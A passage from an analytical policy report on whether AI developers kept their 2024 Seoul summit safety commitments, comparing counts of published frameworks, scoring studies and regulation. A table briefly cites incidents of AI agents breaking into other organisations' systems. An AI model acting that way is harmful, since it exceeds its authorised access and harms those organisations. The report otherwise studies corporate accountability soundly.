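The disagreements come partly from these choices about whom to compare, and partly from the schemes themselves. The EPA's 33/50 program named 17 chemicals and set a numerical goal, while Responsible Care prescribed management practices but set no target for reducing pollution. The evidence for 33/50 is somewhat better, which fits the idea that specific promises work better than general ones, but two schemes are too few to prove it. If the idea is right, the Seoul promise to publish a framework by a known date is more likely to have had an effect than the promises to act "as appropriate".

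Researchers could do these studies only because a law required companies to report their toxic releases to a public register, whether or not they had joined a scheme. No comparable register exists for dangerous capabilities or failed safeguards in AI models. The studies also covered thousands of facilities, while the Seoul commitments have twenty signatories, too few for the same statistical methods.

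Having few members can help a voluntary scheme, since they can watch each other more easily. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the US nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, which one scholar judged highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. That body had few members, and government regulation limited the competition between them. It could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It twice showed the Commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the Commission ordered a shutdown. Frontier AI developers are also few, but they compete fiercely, and the United States has no equivalent of the Commission for AI.

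### The counterfactual, and four ways to estimate it

To tell whether a promise worked, researchers need to know what the company would have done without the summit or the promise. Nobody can observe this, so they have to infer it from a comparison.

Comparing a company's conduct before and after it signed shows whether something changed and when, but not why, because laws, models and public opinion may have changed at the same time. A badly chosen starting date can make the comparison worse, as the 33/50 figures show. The comparison is more useful when researchers also look at something the promise didn't cover, as Arora and Cason did with the untargeted chemicals. For example, if a developer published more about biological risks after Seoul, researchers could check whether it also published more about its energy use. If it did, a general move towards openness might explain both.

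Comparing signatories with non-signatories helps to rule out causes that affect all companies equally. But signatories may have been more careful from the start, or less careful, as in Responsible Care. The comparison can also hide a real effect if the promise raises expectations for the whole industry, because non-signatories will then improve too. For Seoul, the main difficulty is finding comparable non-signatories, because so many of the leading developers signed.

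Outsiders can score how well companies have kept their promises. Wang and colleagues turned the promises that companies made to the White House from 2023 onwards into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what 16 companies had published. A low score may mean that a company did nothing or that it disclosed nothing. Even a perfect score would not show that the promise caused the conduct. Wang and colleagues therefore want companies to report what they did about each commitment, so that outsiders can see whether the companies changed their behavior.

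The fourth method is to trace a single decision through dated documents and the accounts of people who were there. If a company had scheduled a launch, postponed it at some cost and cited its Seoul promise in internal messages at the time, that would be strong evidence that the promise mattered, particularly if no law required the delay. A press release giving the same explanation months later would be much weaker evidence. Companies also choose which decisions to publicise, so a well-documented case can show that a promise mattered once, but not how often promises matter.

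### Other reasons for the same conduct

Whichever method they use, researchers have to consider other causes. Several could lead a developer to do what it promised in Seoul.

| Other cause | Date | Conduct it could explain |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Duties on general-purpose models since August 2025; Commission's enforcement powers since August 2026 | Writing a framework, assessing severe risks, cooperating with regulators |
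| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publishing a framework and following it |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Preparing safety policies in advance |
| Incidents, such as agents breaking into other organisations' systems | Disclosed in summer 2026 | Tighter controls on training and testing |
| Business customers | Throughout | Better security and documentation |
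| Staff and recruits | Throughout | More safety research and testing |

The dates are of limited help in working out why a company acted, because companies often prepare for a law before it takes effect. A developer that published a framework in late 2025 may have been keeping its Seoul promise, preparing for SB 53, or both. The effect of an incident is easier to identify if a company changes its controls within days.

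### How the safety framework became a legal duty

The EU and California have both made safety frameworks part of their rules, in different ways.

The EU's AI Act places binding duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. A company can show that it complies by signing the Code of Practice, and must then give the AI Office a framework that meets the Code's criteria. The Code is more precise than the Seoul text. Signatories have to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, so that they plan ahead for a more dangerous model. The Act still applies to companies that decline to sign the Code.

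California's SB 53 is more direct, requiring a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, according to the text METR quotes. The framework must explain how the developer sets its thresholds and cover models it uses only internally. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A million dollars is a small sum for a leading developer, so the embarrassment of an official finding may deter it more.

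These laws could be the summits' largest effect on companies. If legislators took the idea from Seoul, the summit has influenced even developers that never signed, and a comparison of signatories with non-signatories would miss that influence. But the resemblance doesn't prove that the idea came from Seoul, because legislators could have copied the frameworks that companies had published before the summit. Only drafting records or the legislators' own accounts could settle how much the summit contributed.

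SB 53 keeps one weakness of the voluntary frameworks, which is that developers write their own thresholds. A company that can be fined for breaking its framework has a reason to promise less in it. The law might therefore lead companies to follow their frameworks more closely but also to write weaker ones. A researcher who checked only whether companies kept their promises would record this as progress.

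The laws also make it harder to tell from recent conduct what effect the Seoul promises have had. The best period to study runs from the summit in May 2024 to the start of the EU duties in August 2025, though companies already knew those duties were coming. Later conduct is most informative where companies have endorsed something that neither law routinely requires, such as letting a national institute test a model weeks before its release.

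## Did signatories publish the safety frameworks they promised?

Companies promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published one. But three of the twelve already had a framework before the Seoul summit, and the other nine may have had reasons besides the promise to write one.

### The record at the deadline

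The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit watchdog on technology companies, ran a Seoul Commitment Tracker that graded the sixteen original signatories. On 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline, it announced that ten of the sixteen had failed to fulfil every component of the promise in public. Six companies got an F, and Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-.

The tracker's assessments also covered what was in the documents, so some of the ten companies had published a framework. Meta and xAI are among the ten, yet both appear in an early copy of METR's list of published frameworks, which METR must have compiled between 7 February and late March 2025. That copy lists frameworks from ten of the original sixteen companies, although METR labelled xAI's a draft. The six without one were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research body in Abu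 Dhabi. They may well be the six companies that received an F, but The Midas Project did not name those in its announcement.

On 7 February, three days before their frameworks were due, the UK government added four more companies to the list of signatories: Nvidia, the coding start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI (MLex, 2025). Magic was already on METR's early list of publishers. Nvidia was not, but METR counted twelve frameworks in March, so either Nvidia was a few weeks late, which hardly matters for a policy meant to last for years, or METR was slow to record its framework.

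The tracker got a fair amount of attention, including a mention in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency. But none of the six original signatories missing from METR's early list had published a framework by December. If the prospect of public embarrassment led any company to publish, it probably did so before the deadline, while the company could still avoid a bad grade.

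### Twelve of twenty

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists each signatory's status as of December 2025. The table combines these statuses with the dates of the earliest frameworks.

| Position in December 2025 | Companies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Had a framework before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | 3 |
| Published one after the summit | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, xAI | 9 |
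| Published something else | IBM, Samsung | 2 |
| Published none | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 6 |

The number of signatories that kept the promise depends on what counts as a framework. IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices without setting out a policy on severe risks, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) treats both as failures and so finds that eight of the twenty signatories, or 40%, broke the promise. Accepting both documents would bring the number that kept it to fourteen. The stricter reading fits the Seoul text better, because the companies promised a framework "focused on severe risks".

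Inflection is also hard to classify. Wang and colleagues cite Inflection's "Our policy on frontier safety", but METR lists the company as having published no framework, so a document's title is clearly not enough for METR to count it. METR is fairly lenient in other cases, though, and counts Cohere's framework despite finding no capability thresholds in it.

METR's December count appears to be the latest that covers all twenty companies. In late May 2026, METR's home page still referred to twelve published policies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June, covers seven of the signatories. It records published frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for Mistral or Zhipu (now Z.ai). There is therefore no sign that the number rose above twelve in the first half of 2026. More signatories could have published frameworks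 since then, particularly the smaller ones that the index doesn't cover.

These records conflict only on Z.ai. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) listed the company's framework as published and partly implemented. METR found no framework a month later, Zhang and colleagues also found none, and the institute's 2026 index lists the company as having no published framework. The November entry was probably a mistake.

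Mistral has signed the EU's Code of Practice and may have given the AI Office a safety framework that the public can't see, but that would not fulfil a promise to publish.

### Before and after the summit

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, according to Zhang and colleagues. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, adds that the Seoul promise drew on this framework and on those that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted, in 2023 and 2024. Stelling and colleagues describe the twelve frameworks as "following the 2024 AI Seoul Summit", which overstates the summit's role if taken literally.

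The other 17 of the eventual 20 signatories had no framework when the summit opened in May 2024. Nine of those 17, or 53%, had published one by December 2025.

The summit could have prompted at most nine frameworks. Three others already existed, and the remaining eight signatories did not publish the frameworks they had promised. The summit prompted all nine only if none of those companies would have published a framework without it.

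Google DeepMind adopted its framework in the first five months of 2024, when governments and companies were already preparing for the Seoul summit, and it may have wanted to have one ready by then. Crediting the summit with that framework too would raise the maximum to ten. Wang and colleagues cite an overview of safety policies that Meta wrote for the Bletchley summit, but Meta wrote it in response to the British government's earlier request, and METR does not count it as a framework.

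The promise's minimum effect is close to zero, because all nine companies might have published a framework anyway. They already had examples from three leading developers, and a company that sells AI to banks or governments might want such a document for its customers. Some companies could also get help. Campos (2025) mentions in *The EU Code of Practice* that his organisation, SaferAI, co-wrote the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company.

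A simple count can mislead, as Magic's case shows. METR's list seems to run in order of publication, and it puts Magic ahead of Naver, whose framework the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) dates to 2024. If that order is right, Magic published its policy before it became a signatory in February 2025, so its own promise can't have prompted the policy, although the example set in Seoul might have. Magic may have been willing to sign because it had already done the work, and comparing signatories with other companies would wrongly attribute that work to the promise.

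The pace of publication before the summit gives a rough estimate of the summit's effect. Three companies adopted frameworks in the eight months from September 2023 to the summit. At that rate, about four more would have done so in the ten months to March 2025. Nine did, so the summit might account for about five. Three companies are a weak basis for a trend, and counting from the date of the first framework overstates the earlier pace and so understates the summit's effect. But new practices often spread faster once the leading companies have adopted them, in which case five would be too many.

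The count also stopped rising soon after the deadline. All nine new frameworks were out by March 2025, and METR's total was the same in December. If frameworks had been spreading on their own, a few more companies would probably have published during the rest of the year. Every company likely to publish may already have done so, but a deadline explains both the rush to publish and the lack of new frameworks afterwards. It is reasonable to think the summit brought several of the nine forward.

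### Chinese companies with and without a signature

Most of the leading developers that never signed are Chinese, so China offers the best available comparison between signatories and non-signatories. None of the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, had published a framework by December 2025. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which did not sign, had not published one by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. Signing therefore made no visible difference among Chinese developers. Of the 14 signatories from other countries that had no framework before the summit, nine published one.

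In December 2024, DeepSeek and Alibaba were among seventeen companies that signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments under China's state-backed AI Industry Alliance. The Carnegie Endowment found strong similarities with the Seoul text, including promises to test models for severe threats by attacking them, to be open about the models' capabilities and limits, and to set up internal structures for security. Zhang and colleagues add that the companies pledged to assess safety before release and to keep testing throughout a model's life. As both sources describe them, the Chinese commitments contain no dated promise to publish thresholds, so DeepSeek and Alibaba have not broken such a promise.

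The Chinese industry updated its commitments in July 2025 and added a promise to strengthen the assessment of misuse risks "in frontier fields". Five companies that had not signed the first version joined. DeepSeek was absent from this second round, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*

A company that hasn't published a framework may still be addressing severe risks. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and to carry out cyberattacks, but it has not disclosed the results. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published any risk evaluation results. In China, the gap is partly a lack of disclosure, and signatories promised in Seoul to disclose.

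Chinese law may help to explain this. Since August 2023, providers of public-facing generative AI that could influence public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Much of a Chinese developer's compliance effort therefore goes into meeting these rules, which mainly concern content, discrimination and individual rights and don't require a public document about catastrophic risks like the framework promised in Seoul. China's government also backed neither of the statements that governments made in Seoul, so Zhipu had little reason to expect questions at home about an unkept promise.

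The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, published a framework with Concordia AI in July 2025, although it had not signed in Seoul. The framework's "yellow lines" serve as early warnings, and its "red lines" mark unacceptable risks. A model that approaches a yellow line needs more protection and oversight before work continues, while crossing a red line can lead to limits on its development or release. The framework includes detailed thresholds for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control.

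The laboratory has also applied its framework to the risks of current models, in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report already revised several times by February 2026. This is more than some signatories have shown in public. However, the laboratory is not quite comparable with a company, because a nonprofit that publishes an example for others to follow has less to lose from a strict threshold than a developer with a product to launch.

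It is still evidence that an organisation can write a framework without making an international promise, though the idea may have reached Shanghai through the Seoul commitments or directly from Anthropic or OpenAI.

### Whether companies were preparing for the law

Someone who doubts the summit's influence could argue that late publishers were getting ready for the European and Californian laws.

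The dates only partly support the idea that regulation led companies to publish. All nine new frameworks were public by March 2025, before the EU's Code of Practice came out in July and California's governor signed SB 53 in September. No other signatory published one as the laws approached. If regulation had been the main reason, the count should have risen in the second half of the year.

European law also poorly explains which individual companies published frameworks. Mistral, which is based in the EU and signed the Code, had no public framework, while Meta published one despite declining to sign. The Code requires companies to give their frameworks to a regulator, so European law better explains why companies write frameworks than why they publish them.

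A more modest version of the objection is stronger, namely that the summit may have changed when the companies published more than whether they did. The EU had adopted its AI Act before most of the nine published, so they knew they would soon need some kind of risk policy. A company in that position gives up little by finishing the document a few months early and getting credit for it in Paris. Earlier publication still has some value, since outsiders could read and criticise the frameworks before legislators finished their rules.

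Regulation may have affected the content of the frameworks more than the number of companies that have one. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks or updates as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. All five had already published a framework.

### Companies without a frontier model

Some signatories that published no framework could argue that they didn't need one, because the Seoul commitments concern frontier models and a company that doesn't build one has no severe risks of this kind to manage. On this view, a missing framework from a small developer is not alarming.

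This is a fair defence for a company that has left the frontier or never reached it. It may apply to Inflection, 01.AI and the Technology Innovation Institute, which the Future of Life Institute did not include among the nine leading developers in its 2026 index. Excluding these three would raise the share of companies that published after the summit from nine of 17 to nine of 14, or 64%.

The companies promised to publish by a set date, with no exception for those whose models fell behind. Smaller developers such as Cohere, Naver and Magic kept that promise. Magic's policy shows how a company can publish a framework before it has a dangerous model. It names the capabilities that would worry the company, such as helping a non-expert make a virus capable of causing a pandemic, and commits Magic to developing detailed tests for them before it deploys frontier coding models. METR has also written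 a sample framework for companies that have not reached the frontier.

The defence is weaker for Mistral. In May 2026 it was developing a model for banks without access to Anthropic's Mythos and would probably pitch it as a lower-risk European alternative, according to The Star's *Mistral developing new AI model for banks lacking Mythos access* (2026). It wasn't clear how the two models would compare, and Mistral may owe its place in the Future of Life Institute's index partly to a rule requiring at least one company from each leading AI continent. Even so, a developer that offers banks a substitute for one of the world's most capable models can't easily claim that a frontier safety framework is irrelevant to it.

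Z.ai has even less excuse. In 2026 the US institute, then called CAISI, assessed the capabilities, security and safeguards of its GLM-5.2 model and compared it with American and Chinese frontier models. The company also appears concerned about advanced AI. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. He was the only head of a company in the Future of Life Institute's index to sign it.

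In September 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China listed a staged release of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, among the month's developments. Releasing a model in stages can give a developer time to notice problems, so Z.ai may be taking precautions without a published framework. But without one, outsiders can't tell what result would make the company stop the release between stages.

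## What scoring studies find about promises and conduct

A company can keep its Seoul promise to publish a safety framework and still commit to very little. Researchers have therefore scored what companies wrote in their frameworks and what they have disclosed about their conduct. Most companies score poorly on both, although a low score can have several explanations.

### What the twelve frameworks contain

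METR compared the twelve published frameworks in December 2025 without scoring them. It looked for nine elements and listed the companies whose frameworks include each one.

| Element | Frameworks that include it | Companies whose frameworks lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Security of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards for models in use | 12 | None |
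| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Bringing out a model's full capabilities in tests | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| Updating the policy | 12 | None |

The rows on halting matter most, because clause IV of the Seoul commitments could require a company to stop development or deployment. Only six of the twenty signatories had published frameworks with conditions for halting both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Cohere's framework contains conditions for neither, and eight signatories had published no framework.

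The three frameworks without capability thresholds don't necessarily breach the Seoul text, which also allows other kinds of threshold.

METR recorded only whether an element was present, so very different frameworks can look alike. It credits both Amazon and xAI with covering the security of model weights, but Amazon spends nearly three pages on its security and names the encryption standards it uses, while xAI states only that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards". Stelling and colleagues, who scored the same frameworks, gave Amazon 74% for these measures and xAI 0%.

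### How a framework gets its score

Stelling and colleagues did their study at SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria form four groups of equal weight, covering how a company identifies risks, how it decides what level of risk is acceptable, what protections it plans, and who makes and checks the decisions.

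A framework gets 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 50% for a moderately detailed treatment with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Firm commitments earn more than wording such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the first round of scoring, and two others reviewed the results for consistency. They published quotations and reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check how they reached each one.

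One criterion concerns risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company is willing to accept. A company can express this as a number of deaths, an amount of economic damage, or a scenario it must prevent, and should do so for every type of risk it covers.

- Meta got 75%, because it lists catastrophic outcomes for each type of risk, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud.
- xAI got 50%. It set a limit for misuse, at more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but none for loss of control.
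- Google DeepMind got 10%. It refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms, and it sets no acceptance criteria for models that pursue goals of their own.

A separate criterion requires a company to state the probability of harm it would accept. No company scored above 10%. OpenAI counts thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, as severe harm, but it doesn't give a probability. One example of a complete tolerance in the study is a less than 1% chance of more than $500 million in economic damage per year.

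Every company scored below 25% on risk tolerance as a whole. Almost all scored 0% for seeking outside guidance on how much risk to accept, though the Seoul text calls for some input from trusted outsiders when a company sets its thresholds. Companies may have consulted people without recording it in their frameworks, but then the public can't tell whom they asked.

### Low scores, and the 54% that companies could reach

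Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. G42 got 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, xAI and Nvidia 16% each, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%.

These figures measure how far each text falls short of an ideal that Stelling and colleagues call aspirational. Anthropic's 34% doesn't measure how safe the company is or what share of its Seoul promises it kept. Aviation and nuclear power developed their practices over decades, partly by learning from accidents, while the oldest AI framework dates from 2023.

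Comparing companies with each other avoids part of this problem. A company that copied the best passage on each criterion from its peers would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest on governance, where combining the best practices would earn 75% and the median company scores 20%. Most companies could set up a risk committee or an internal audit like a bank's without new scientific research. Combining the best practices for deciding what risk is acceptable would earn only 39%, perhaps because nobody has yet developed good methods of doing so for frontier AI.

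Smaller developers wrote some of the best passages. Naver promises to evaluate its models every three months, or whenever performance increases sixfold. G42 has a dedicated risk committee and promises annual external audits. Companies outside the five leading developers had the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria. This could mean that the leading developers could learn from them, or that a company can more easily write ambitious promises when it will probably never have to carry them out.

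SaferAI ranked G42 third after helping to write its framework, a conflict of interest disclosed in the study. Some of G42's marks count toward the 54%, so that figure may be slightly too high. The conflict matters much less for the low scores of the other eleven companies.

Almost all the frameworks share some gaps. Nine of the twelve companies scored 0% for having a process to discover risks they hadn't already thought of, and the others scored at most 10%. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

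### Thresholds that outsiders can't check

Few frameworks meet the Seoul text's requirement that people be able to tell whether a model has breached a threshold. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for quantitative thresholds, and many use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without explaining how much help to an attacker would be meaningful.

OpenAI shows that a developer can be more precise. One of its thresholds for AI that improves itself is met when a model improves by a generation in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and that pace is sustained for several months. This specifies what to measure, though people could still argue over what counts as a generation.

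The frameworks are also imprecise about safeguards. No company states a measurable target, such as keeping the success rate of attempts to trick the model below 1%. Without one, a company can conclude that its safeguards are good enough after almost any test result, and outsiders have little basis for disagreeing.

Policies on halting development can also be vague. No company scored above 50% for its policy on halting when protections fall short. OpenAI commits to halting at its most serious capability threshold but doesn't address withdrawing a model already in use. xAI "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if it considers the risk material and unjustifiable. Stelling and colleagues scored this wording 50%, whereas METR did not count it as a condition for halting development, so deciding whether a framework contains a promise can require judgement.

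Several companies tie their precautions to what competitors do. Meta's most serious threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario, so it might not apply once a rival had released an equally dangerous model. The version of Anthropic's policy in the study allowed the company to consider weaker safeguards if a competitor had reached the same capability without equivalent protections, because Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little extra risk.

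Each company's reasoning may be sound by itself, but together such clauses could lower standards across the industry. If one developer relaxes its safeguards, a second can cite the first to justify doing the same, and a third can cite both, without any of them breaking its own framework. Promises were supposed to reassure developers that their rivals would take precautions, but these clauses show that some developers feel little reassurance.

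### Commitments that weakened between versions

Google DeepMind and xAI changed their frameworks during the study, which let Stelling and colleagues compare the old and new texts. Both companies had weakened some of their commitments.

In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outside testers attack its safeguards. In the August version, it said only that it might give vetted testers or government agencies fuller versions of its publications. xAI also promised in the draft to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but the August version says it "may" do so.

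An earlier version of Google DeepMind's safety framework set a threshold for AI that substantially speeds up AI research, such as by doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress. The next version refers only to "historical rates". The company also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function" and allowed comparisons with competitors' risks to justify releasing a model.

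Some changes to Google DeepMind's framework made it worse, but the Future of Life Institute credits the company with adding coverage of manipulation, misalignment and models in internal use. A framework can cover more risks while becoming less precise, and an overall score may hide both changes.

A company may also have good reasons for a change, such as finding that its old threshold was hard to measure. The Seoul text allows for this but requires companies to explain changes publicly. If Stelling and colleagues are right that neither company clearly justified these revisions, both failed to meet that requirement. Two companies are too few to establish an industry-wide trend, but their revisions show that a promise can be weakened considerably after the deadline for publishing it, when it gets less scrutiny.

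### The White House commitments

Wang and colleagues studied conduct more directly, but they scored a different set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments that sixteen companies made to the White House between July 2023 and July 2024. The results don't measure whether any company kept a promise made at a summit, but they suggest how such companies treat voluntary promises, since ten of the sixteen also agreed to the Seoul commitments at some point.

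The researchers took the wording of their 30 yes-or-no questions from the commitments. For example, the commitment on societal risks became four questions, about whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, protects privacy and protects children. For each question, they looked through what the company had published by the end of 2024. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so each company controlled the evidence they used to judge it.

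The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Apple joined in July 2024, so it had about five months to act and publish, compared with about seventeen for the first group.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Membership may have encouraged better practices, but companies with large safety teams were probably also more likely to join. The scoring method may also have raised members' scores, because one indicator is whether a company belongs to an information-sharing forum or has a similar mechanism.

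Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the sixteen got 0%, so the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) must have averaged slightly more than half. Some of the eleven largely don't develop their own models, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the commitment doesn't fit them well, but it does fit Meta, which also got 0%.

A low score on weight security is especially hard to interpret, because a company that described its defences in detail could help a thief. But a company could disclose that an outside auditor had checked its defences, which would not reveal how they work. The researchers also argue that most companies could publish more information without harming their security, finances or reputation.

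They suggest that companies report their progress about six months after making a commitment. They also want governments to tailor commitments to particular companies or kinds of business. In Seoul, OpenAI and much smaller developers agreed to the same text.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades text and conduct together in its AI Safety Index. The fourth edition, from July 2026, covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. The institute's staff collected public evidence and surveyed the companies. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, with no fixed weights for the indicators. The institute averaged their grades for each area and then averaged the six area grades.

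An A is worth 4.0 on its scale, a B 3.0 and a C 2.0. The table lists the new grades alongside the scores from the Future of Life Institute's previous edition in December 2025.

| Company | Overall grade, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 | Score, December 2025 | Grade for safety framework, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.67 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.31 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 2.08 | C |
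| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.10 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | 1.12 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | 0.98 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 1.17 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 1.02 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not included | F |

Seven of the eight companies graded in both editions scored lower in July. The top three fell by only a few hundredths, which could be because the institute had added a reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. xAI's score fell by almost half, which is harder to explain this way. However, xAI also didn't answer the survey, for the first time since the first edition.

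Alibaba and DeepSeek are the only companies in the index that did not sign the Seoul commitments, and both scored poorly. But the signatories Z.ai, xAI and Mistral also scored poorly, and Alibaba ranked above two of them. The top four companies are all signatories, but three of them had frameworks before Seoul. Signing is therefore a weak predictor of a company's rank, even though the index includes an indicator for adherence to the Seoul commitments.

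The reviewers' comments are more useful than the overall grades for judging particular promises. For example, on the promise to assess risks before release, reviewers found that no company had run human uplift trials on its flagship model in the index. These trials compare how well people manage a harmful task with and without the model's help. Almost no company had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety tests, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI had offered to pay outside testers. OpenAI reported that outsiders finished testing only after its own staff had used the model widely for some time.

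The reviewers said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. These are four of the six companies with both kinds of halting condition in METR's table. The index doesn't cover the other two, G42 and Microsoft. The findings may differ partly because METR recorded whether the versions it read had such conditions, while the reviewers judged whether the conditions were strict enough.

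Anthropic's grade for its framework rose from C+ to B-, although one reviewer thought its retreat in 2026 had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Reviewers liked the framework's detailed thresholds and provisions for outside review, which may have outweighed the weaker pledge. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. Someone who cares mainly about clause IV would probably have given Anthropic a lower grade.

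Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the index as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. That is a fair reading of the pause pledges, but it fits less well with the fuller frameworks that several companies published over the same period. The grades alone would not support it, since the leaders' overall scores barely moved.

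### Silence and the choice of criteria

A company that publishes nothing about a practice usually gets no credit for it. This is reasonable when researchers score a framework, because the companies promised to set out their plans in public. It is a bigger problem when researchers score conduct, because most of the White House commitments didn't require companies to publish evidence. A company with excellent protection against disloyal staff could keep its promise on that practice and still score 0%.

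The Future of Life Institute uses its survey to reduce this problem. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy, but Meta and Google DeepMind got some credit for details they gave in the survey or for related procedures they had published. Companies that don't respond can't earn credit through the survey. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond in 2026 either, which may have lowered their grades. The institute can't verify what companies tell it, so a company that exaggerates could get a better grade than one that doesn't respond.

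A good framework can also make a company look better than it is. xAI committed to sharing evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Stelling and colleagues could not reflect this in their scores because they judged only the frameworks' text. They also judged whether a framework describes a process, not how good that process is, so a company can score highly for a clear threshold that is far too lenient.

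The ranking depends on what researchers choose to score. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one percentage point ahead of Google DeepMind, because Meta describes its threat scenarios in more detail and Google DeepMind relies more on optional wording. Google DeepMind is well ahead of Meta in the AI Safety Index, and AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks developers' safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Both of these broader assessments consider factors such as safety research, in which Google DeepMind has a much longer record.

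Some of the index's choices are more debatable. One indicator covers whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and another covers whether it endorsed the October 2025 statement against developing superintelligence. A careful company might decline to do either. These are only two of the 37 indicators, and the reviewers decided how much they mattered, but they reflect the institute's views about what a responsible company should do.

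### The companies' reasons

Companies have given reasons for some of the features that lowered their scores. The Frontier Model Forum has argued that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if its competitors proceeded with weaker safeguards. Cohere left the risk of AI acting autonomously out of its framework because it thought the research on such threats lacked mature methods and clear theoretical models. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, it published a long explanation, which Stelling and colleagues cite as a better way to change a framework.

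The general argument for flexibility has some merit. Nobody knows exactly which test result would show that a model can help cause a pandemic, and a company that set a numerical threshold too early might measure the wrong thing. Stelling and colleagues accept that the frameworks may work reasonably well for helping companies learn, but think they work much less well for helping the public hold companies to account, which is how legislators have begun to use them.

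Scientific uncertainty also can't explain all the low marks. Even without better tests, a company can name the person who can stop a release and let an auditor check whether it followed its own rules. Seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored 0% on internal audit, which is harder to defend than missing probabilities.

### Where the studies agree, and what none of them measured

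OpenAI and Anthropic are at or near the top in all three scoring studies, and companies differ widely in each. The agreement between the studies counts for less because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its grades on frameworks. Wang and colleagues worked more independently, using their own method to assess earlier promises, and also found that a few leading developers scored much higher than the rest.

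The three studies also agree that outsiders can verify very little. The researchers had to rely mostly on companies' own accounts, and they all call for more outside checking. An auditor with access to internal records could distinguish a company that does nothing from one that does a lot but doesn't disclose it.

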